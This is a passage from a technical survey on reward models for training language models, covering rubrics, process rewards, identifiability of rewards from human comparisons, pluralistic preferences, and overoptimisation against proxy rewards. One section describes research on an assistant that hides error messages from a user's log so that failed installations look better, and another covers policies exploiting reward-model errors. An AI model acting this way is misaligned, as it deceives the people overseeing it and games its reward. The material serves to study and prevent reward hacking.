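| What the judge saw besides the prompt and reply | HealthBench score after training |
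|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer, because rubrics written without one did hardly better than the reference answer alone. The gains on HealthBench may also overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench grades by rubric and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged replies in both training and the main evaluation. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, the relative improvement over plain ratings was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

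More recent work keeps the basic method and changes where the criteria come from. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model reads seven ranked replies to each query and writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5, which stay fixed throughout training. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a separate model to write the rubrics for long research reports, and a judge with 235 billion parameters scores the reports against them. A fixed rubric cannot penalise an unforeseen fault that the policy picks up later.

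### Credit for steps and tokens

If a long solution earns only a single 0 at the end, the learning algorithm has no direct evidence of where the solution went wrong. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards by how often they arrive. An outcome-level reward arrives only at the last token, a step-level reward at the end of each reasoning step, and a token-level reward at every token.

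A process reward model reads a problem and the solution up to a given step, and scores that step. For a four-step proof it might return 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, a sign that the mistake is in the third step. Step labels can come from people, which is expensive, or from a search that tries many continuations from each step and records how many reach the right answer. If eight continuations in ten succeed from step two and only one in ten from step three, step three is probably wrong. The search needs problems with known answers, and it can mislabel a bad step if the solver recovers from it.

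The way trainers combine step scores also affects what the policy learns to do. In the standard formulation that Pan and colleagues give, the policy maximises the sum of the step scores. A correct solution with eight steps scored 0.9 each then gets a reward of 7.2, while an equally correct one with four such steps gets 3.6, so the policy can increase its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Using the lowest step score instead removes that incentive.

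Generative reward models have the same credit problem in their own training. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-OPD* that a careful analysis and a lucky guess both earn the full reward if the verdict is right. They also found that skills interfere with each other when one model learns them together. A reward model trained to judge only mathematics scored 96.4% on mathematical comparisons, but 92.6% when its training also included code and safety data.

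Their remedy is on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to the student's own text. They first trained three teachers by reinforcement learning, one each for mathematics, code and safety. The student then wrote its own analyses, and the matching teacher scored every token. The score, or signal, is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is ln 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. With the probabilities reversed, the signal is −0.69.

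Across eight benchmarks and two starting models, the distilled student scored 4.60% to 5.55% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained by reinforcement learning on the mixed data. It nearly matched the specialist teachers, and one version beat its teacher on safety. It scored lower than the mixed-data model on one creative-writing test (65.0% versus 67.7%). Giving the teachers written criteria raised accuracy by 1.7 points but lengthened the average analysis from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

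### Verifiers and the division of labour

Gunjal and colleagues treat a verifier as a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1. The important difference is that a rubric is usually scored by a judge model, whose answer to a question like "Does the reply recommend a safe dose?" depends on what it learned from text and human feedback. A program that compares two numbers or runs a unit test uses no learned judgment. A policy can still exploit a verifier, for instance by passing a weak test with incorrect code, but not by sounding convincing.

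Verifiers work only where someone can specify the right result in advance, and recent training reports describe using them for such tasks. *K2-Think* (2025), a report on a language model system for reasoning, describes reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. One reason it gives is that this method is simpler and costs less than preference-based training. Wang and colleagues note that no such check exists for general conversation and other open-ended requests, and that developers still depend on learned rewards there. Developers now use rubrics for some of these requests, including medical advice and research reports.

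Rubrics can also help with problems that have definite answers, because a verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions. It also reports that using verifiers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

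Developers can also keep different rewards separate during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model family, describes specialist models, each trained by reinforcement learning with prompts and reward signals for its own domain. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation in place of its previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage, so no single reward had to cover every kind of task.

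### Where a single score still wins

The strongest evidence for plain scalar models comes from the benchmark comparison in "Diffusion Reward Models". An eight-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork's second series, trained on the 26 million filtered pairs described earlier, averaged 76.9%. DeepSeek-GRM, with more than three times as many parameters, averaged 65.6% with one verdict per comparison. As judges, GPT-4o averaged 67.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68.5%. The scalar model also led on the comparisons with objectively correct answers, scoring 75.1% to GPT-4o's 67.1%.

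Skywork's scalar reward models also hold up against models that reason only when needed. Xue and colleagues' largest such model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 79.2% on RM-Bench, below the Skywork model's 82.6%. Their seven-billion-parameter version only tied an older Skywork scalar model of about the same size, at 70.1%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the design, because the models learned from different data. When DeepSeek trained both kinds on matching data, the generative one scored 1.3 points higher overall but 6.9 points lower on correctness. The quality and quantity of labels therefore seem to matter more than whether the model writes an analysis. Written reasoning during labeling may also account for part of the Skywork model's accuracy, since language models produced most of its labels. The general-purpose judges date from 2024, so newer ones may close the gap.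 A scalar model would still need much less compute, because it processes each reply in one pass and writes nothing.

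## What human comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model of any design can learn only what its labels reveal, so it can be wrong before anyone trains a policy against it. The labels may fit several reward functions equally well, and the developers may be mistaken about how people choose. The labelers may disagree, or see only part of what the system did. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't fix these problems.

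### Different rewards, identical choices

Besides the arbitrary constant in the scores, reward functions for tasks with several steps can differ in less obvious ways and still lead to the same choices between complete runs. The best-known example is *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, with 0 for states where the run ends. Then replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

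R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a corridor has three cells (start, middle and exit), with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and γ = 0.9. A run of two moves has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the middle cell has a potential of 2 and the others 0, the move into the middle earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the move to the exit earns 1 − 2 = −1. These rewards seem to encourage reaching the middle and discourage leaving it, but the return is still 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. A run that wastes one step in the middle has a return of 0.81 under both reward functions. The added terms cancel along the way, leaving only the potential of the first state, so all runs from the same start shift by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

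*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function have no effect on human comparisons, assuming unlimited data and people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If people compare complete runs, their choices are unaffected by potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and by changes to the rewards of moves that no run can reach. If they compare clips of any length, starting at any point, their choices are unaffected only by changes to the rewards of moves that the environment makes impossible.

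These results depend on the noise in people's choices, because perfectly consistent choices would reveal only how people rank the outcomes. Suppose a quick crossing of the maze is worth 10, a failed one 0, and a slow one either 5 or 9. The ranking is the same either way, but a quick route that fails 40% of the time is worth 6 on average, which is better than a slow crossing worth 5 and worse than one worth 9.

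Human comparisons don't determine the reward for impossible moves, which matters when the environment changes. Suppose a button in a corridor always takes the robot to a green room, and there is no other way in. People prefer clips in which the robot presses the button. A reward of 1 for pressing it fits their choices exactly as well as a reward of 1 for arriving in the green room, because every clip contains both events or neither. No test in this building would distinguish a robot trained on one reward from a robot trained on the other. If someone then rewires the button to lead to a red room and opens a door to the green one, the robot trained on the button reward goes to the red room, and the one trained on the room reward goes through the door.

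Learning from an expert's demonstrations can leave even more open, because the expert's actions depend only on the average reward over each action's possible outcomes. On the maze's slippery floor, where one move in ten fails, a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for slipping averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for moving and 9 for slipping. If half of all moves fail, the averages become 0.5 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any choice of average rewards for actions wherever the dynamics have changed, some reward function produces those averages and fits all the original data. This result applies only when rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Comparisons of clips avoid this particular problem because a clip shows whether the robot slipped.

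The natural remedy is to collect data in several environments. A few clips in which the button leads elsewhere would show what people value. Skalse and colleagues show that combining data sources with different gaps always reduces the ambiguity, but most sources have similar gaps within a single environment. Trainers therefore have to guess which features of the environment might change. If the system ends up mostly in states that the training environment never reached, the data provide no guarantees.

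### When people don't choose as the formula assumes

These results assume that the formula for human choice is right. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared learners with a correct model of a person's bias to learners that always assumed noisy but rational choices. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the biases did. In one grid world, a short-sighted person sees only the nearer of two rewards and heads for it. A learner that assumes the person sees both infers that the nearer reward is not much smaller than the other, even when it is much smaller.

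Nobody has a perfect model of human choice, so it matters whether small errors in the model stay small in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, gave two answers. For tasks with continuous actions, they proved that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, however, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset. Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises never becomes attractive again. Under that assumption,

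expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here the divergence is between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model of it, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

The experiments agreed with the second theorem. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from their play. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model changed from a near-perfect pilot to one more like the real players, the error in the inferred position shrank, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inference. This is encouraging, but the data were demonstrations, and preference labels can go wrong in other ways.

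Human comparisons don't show how much of the difference between two replies the annotator noticed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) represents this with a number β, which multiplies the true difference in quality and can vary from pair to pair. Suppose reply A is truly better than B, and B better than C, but A is a dense technical answer that annotators skim. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. The majority chooses the better reply in every pair. Without β, however, no single set of scores can reproduce all three rates. The best fit ranks B above A, because B beats C by a much wider margin and the fit treats differences that annotators failed to notice as small differences in quality.

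More labels can't show whether a 50–50 split means that two replies are equally good or that their difference is hard to see. Even if trainers know β, which measures how sensitive labelers' choices are to differences in quality, they need about four times as many labels to tell which reply is better when β is half as large.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. In an existing dataset, 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer. It gave only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was, while the response time gave 0.035 bits. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, so response times may be less useful for real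 annotation.

People's preferences can also form cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in win rates, compared with 2.5% expected by chance, which is significant evidence against any single ranking score. The effect is small, though, and weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. It may also come from pooling different people and prompts rather than from inconsistent individuals.

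### Whose preferences the score represents

Pooling matters because the reward model usually doesn't know who gave each label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input. They proved that, when people compare all pairs equally often and the model is flexible enough, its scores rank replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

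Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average (Borda count) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model puts B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The win rates are also very close to those in the example of skimmed answers, where everyone would choose A after careful reading. In this case, two groups want different things. The two cases are very hard to tell apart from anonymous labels, although they may call for different rewards.

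Whether B should win is debatable. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours compromises that most people find acceptable. Critics usually object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The influence of C is harder to defend. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won with 60% of the votes. C could even be a clumsy paraphrase of B, in which case B wins because the language model happened to write two versions of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near neighbours, but the result depends on how the trainers choose to measure similarity between replies.

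Another problem arises when one group cares much more than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of 20 for each of the 20% who need it and −1 for each of the others. Its average value is 3.2 per user, but users prefer the reply without it in 80% of the comparisons. If the differences between people have the same distribution for every reply, the fitted ranking matches the average value. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone.

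They propose that the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each reply. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which half of the labels reward helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels did so 25.1% of the time. When a model that predicted a range judged each reply by the very low end of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When the new model did not use the low end, its rate was 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model's. A wide range shows that labels conflict, but not which group should prevail. Scoring replies by the low end would probably also penalise the information about grants.

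Trainers can also choose a different voting rule. If they take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, the model ranks replies by the number of contests they win, so A comes first. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes training losses that imitate this and other rules, which makes the choice explicit. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats on average. In this cycle, the mixture gives each reply equally often, and in the 60–40 example it always gives A. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicate replies can still change the mixture.

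If labels split evenly and each person made only one comparison, developers cannot tell whether everyone is indifferent or two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the groups. Developers could also use the extra comparisons to give each user a separate reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few shared reward functions and gives each annotator their own weights over them.

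Predicting individual tastes remains difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick which of two good replies suited a particular user. The best accuracy in any of three subject areas was 75.94%, compared with 50% for guessing. That model didn't see the user's history, so part of its success probably came from tastes that most users share. Models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, although the benchmark has only one query per user and some of these models were designed to learn from several.

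When one system serves everybody, someone must still decide how to combine the scores. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends collecting labels separately for each quality, such as accuracy or safety, but leaves open how to weigh the qualities. A single reward model also weighs them, though no one has chosen the weights.

### Judging from a partial view

Even people who agree completely can give misleading labels if they can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while its user reads only the log. The user judges each run by what they believe probably happened, so the reward model learns how good the run looks to the user, which may differ from how good it is.

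Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the resulting policy with an optimal one. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than the optimal one, and people overestimate its runs by more on average. In *overjustification*, people underestimate the policy less, but its true return is lower because it gives up some of that return to make a good impression. Neither definition requires intent. They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that looks best but isn't optimal shows at least one of these failures when compared with an optimal policy that doesn't look best.

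Their example of inflation is an assistant that can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, and that half of all attempts fail. An attempt is then worth 1 on average if the assistant shows errors and 0 if it hides them. A hidden failure leaves the log empty, and a user who thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried (worth 0) scores an empty log at −3. To this user, hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average, so training favours it. Training no longer favours hiding them only if the user thinks the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is at least two in three.

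Too much suspicion from the user leads to overjustification. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, and the user prefers it that way. If the user takes an empty log to mean that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant scores better by producing a long, unwanted log of its work.

The proposed remedy is to include the user's beliefs in the formula for their choices. In four small simulations with an artificial user whose beliefs were known exactly, ordinary training never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. The corrected version failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the labels determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that strongly favours hiding errors can therefore fit the labels perfectly. Lang and colleagues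 think one of the three successes was luck, because their theory predicted the same kind of ambiguity there.

When the comparisons leave no ambiguity about the return, small errors in the beliefs we assume evaluators hold cause only small errors in the inferred return. But in practice, beliefs differ between people, and nobody holds a belief about every detail of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) leaves open how to choose among the reward functions that fit the comparisons. Trainers could instead collect some labels from people who see everything, or use a world model to show evaluators the likely consequences of an action. They could also let evaluators question the system about what happened, but then they would need a way to check that its answers are true.

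The learner may also see only part of the environment's state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that must estimate the hidden state from its own model of the environment. Errors in that estimate make the inferred reward less accurate, in addition to the error from having too few labels. An inaccurate world model can therefore distort the reward model even when the human labels are correct.

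## Optimising a policy against a reward model

Developers can use a finished reward model to train the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely, or they can leave the policy unchanged, sample several replies to each prompt, and keep the one that scores highest. Both methods raise the proxy reward, which is the learned score. The gold reward, the score treated as the truth, usually rises too at first. In many experiments it then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called *overoptimisation*.

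### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the tokens in replies that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those in replies that scored worse. Many teams use *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so trainers usually also use the KL penalty.

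In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI team applied the penalty reply by reply:

reward = r(y) − β × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for reply y, π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives that reply, and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting policy. A reply that training has made 20 times as likely loses about 3β, because ln 20 is about 3. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the second term equals β times the KL divergence. The team wanted the penalty to stop the policy from settling on a single kind of reply and to keep its replies similar to those the reward model was trained on.

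The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, A and B, with scores of 1 and 0, the best policy for β = 1 gives A 73% of the time, since e/(e + 1) is 0.73. With β = 0.25 it gives A 98% of the time. Computing this solution directly is infeasible for a language model because normalising the probabilities requires a sum over every possible reply, so reinforcement learning is used to approximate it.

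### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n replies from the starting policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs no training, but every request takes n replies' worth of computing.

It has a KL divergence too, because the returned replies follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary replies. Suppose that no two replies have the same score, and give each reply a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its rank. An ordinary reply is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n replies has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The divergence between the two is

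KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, drawing ten times as many replies adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy answers a yes-or-no question each way half the time, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better answer, which is a divergence of 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. It is close to the true divergence when each possible reply is so unlikely that n draws rarely repeat one, as with a long essay.

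Best-of-n also comes close to the exact solution of the penalised objective. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant that draws n from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are rescaled to be uniform, the variant's divergence is at most 0.007 nats more than that of the exact solution with the same expected proxy reward. Experiments with best-of-n can therefore teach us about optimisation against a reward model in general while using little compute, though reinforcement learning differs in some respects.

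### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because someone has to judge the replies again at every stage of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurement by replacing the people with a "gold" model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as the better reply. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, optimised policies against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

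Two simple curves described the gold reward. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and this β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly the decline sets in. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, it gives:

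| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Going from 16 draws to 43 nearly triples the computing for a gain of 0.03. At about 180,000 draws, the selected reply would on average be no better than a single random one. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak. At twice the value of d where each curve peaks, the best-of-n curve has lost its entire gain and the reinforcement learning curve only 39%, whatever the coefficients. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

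Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the results well when they ran an experiment with up to 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward itself.

The decline shrank smoothly as proxies grew, so the team could predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

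Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, though it works well within one method. A policy can change in ways that affect neither reward but still increase the divergence.

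Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their main runs. When they varied it, the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with and without the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a smaller divergence, so it acted like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward but can't raise that peak.

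### Why the gold reward falls behind

The general pattern is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several mechanisms behind it, only some of which can make the gold reward fall.

The simplest is *regressional Goodhart*. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise. Choosing the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item. If both the gold scores and the noise follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected gold score of a reply is

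expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the factor is 0.8. Replies with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1.6, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 3.2. The shortfall grows, but the average gold score still rises with the proxy score. This kind of noise makes optimisation less productive but never harmful, so it can't explain the falling part of the curves.

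Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation pushes replies beyond the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better among the labelled replies, the proxy may learn to reward length and continue to do so long after extra length has stopped helping. The same error can also arise within the range of the training data, when length merely accompanies something that people value, such as an informative answer. The team did not expect their policies to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they cautioned that the curves might not hold for systems that are.

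The distribution of the reward model's errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose the starting policy produces a reply with a proxy score of at least t with probability 1/t³, so that a score of at least 1,000 occurs once in a billion replies. A policy that produces such a reply once in a thousand gains about 1 in average proxy reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Producing a reply with a score of a million once in a million replies gives the same gain for 0.00003 nats. If these high scores come from error alone, the policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality. If the probability instead falls off as e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires about 1 nat however extreme the score, and the KL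 penalty works.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the true value without bound. They checked two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent of quality. The gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so their proxies' errors were probably larger on the kinds of reply that optimisation favoured.

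### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a September 2026 paper from MIT, supplies one. It treats the gold rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves that the gain over the starting policy is at most

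σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible replies that suit a given prompt. When p is higher, comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. Apart from constants, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

The limit from K holds even if the policy knows every gold reward. The best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average when n is large, and choosing it uses roughly ln n nats, so a policy limited to K nats can gain about σ√(2K). The paper proves that no other policy within K nats does better. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. The labels contain no information about any other reply, so the best estimate of any other reply's value is the average. About 2pM of the compared replies suit the prompt, and the best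 of 2pM normal draws is about σ√(2 ln 2pM) above average.

A policy can get reasonably close to this limit. If annotators compare every pair within a set of √(2M) replies, the policy can use the resulting full ranking to pick the highest-ranked reply that suits the prompt. This guarantees roughly the value given by the same formula with √(2M) in place of 2M, which for large budgets is at worst smaller than the limit by a factor of √2. The benefit of additional labels diminishes quickly. If p and σ are both 1, raising M from 30,000 to 300,000 lifts the upper limit from 4.7 to 5.2.

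The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold model. The team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 replies each. For each training set, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks (R²) when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when they did. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √M explained only 80%. A sampled version of the exact penalised solution gave much the same results as best-of-n.

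These figures are less conclusive than they look, because each curve has two free parameters and is fitted to ten points. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M, at 99.0% against 99.2%, though the difference was clearer for the larger proxies. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels. The experiment involved no human raters and no policy training.

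The law implies that the KL budget K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, developers can raise K by up to 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n sampling means drawing ten times as many samples. Extra comparisons eventually stop helping if K stays fixed, while raising K faster than the logarithm optimises the policy further than the comparisons can support.

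The law is much less helpful for choosing the starting value of K. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the guaranteed gain stops growing at about 6.6 nats (roughly 2,000 draws) and the upper limit at about 13.3 nats (roughly 1.6 million draws). In practice, p is unknown as well. The theory also doesn't describe the decline, because its ideal proxy gives an average score to every reply that nobody compared, so extra optimisation brings no gain but does no harm. A neural network can give such a reply a very high score. Developers therefore still have to find the peak by checking a sample of replies with a more trustworthy judge, as Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n also requires.

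### Curves with other shapes

True reward often rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a proxy, but a proxy can be wrong without causing this. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a nonzero constant, every score is wrong, but the replies are still ranked correctly, so best-of-n never causes a decline. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on which replies they favour.

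Wahi illustrates this with a policy that can give only five replies and two different proxies for the same true reward:

| Reply | Chance under the starting policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting policy's average true reward is 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare replies. Under best-of-n with this proxy, the true reward rises to 0.68 at eight draws because the good reply c appears more often, then falls to 0.29 at 100 draws and 0.10 at 1,000 as reply e replaces it. Proxy B overrates the most common reply, which is worthless. With this proxy, the true reward falls to 0.18 at two draws and does not recover with more.

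The second proxy also shows that a policy can do harm without moving far from its starting point. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy 0.013 nats from the start exploits the proxy's error more than one 0.28 nats away, because the nearer policy moves towards the overrated reply and the farther one moves away from it. A KL limit still gives some protection if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width w, since a divergence of K nats can then change the average error by at most w√(K/2). With w = 1, this bound is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it is 1, the full width of the range, so it guarantees nothing.

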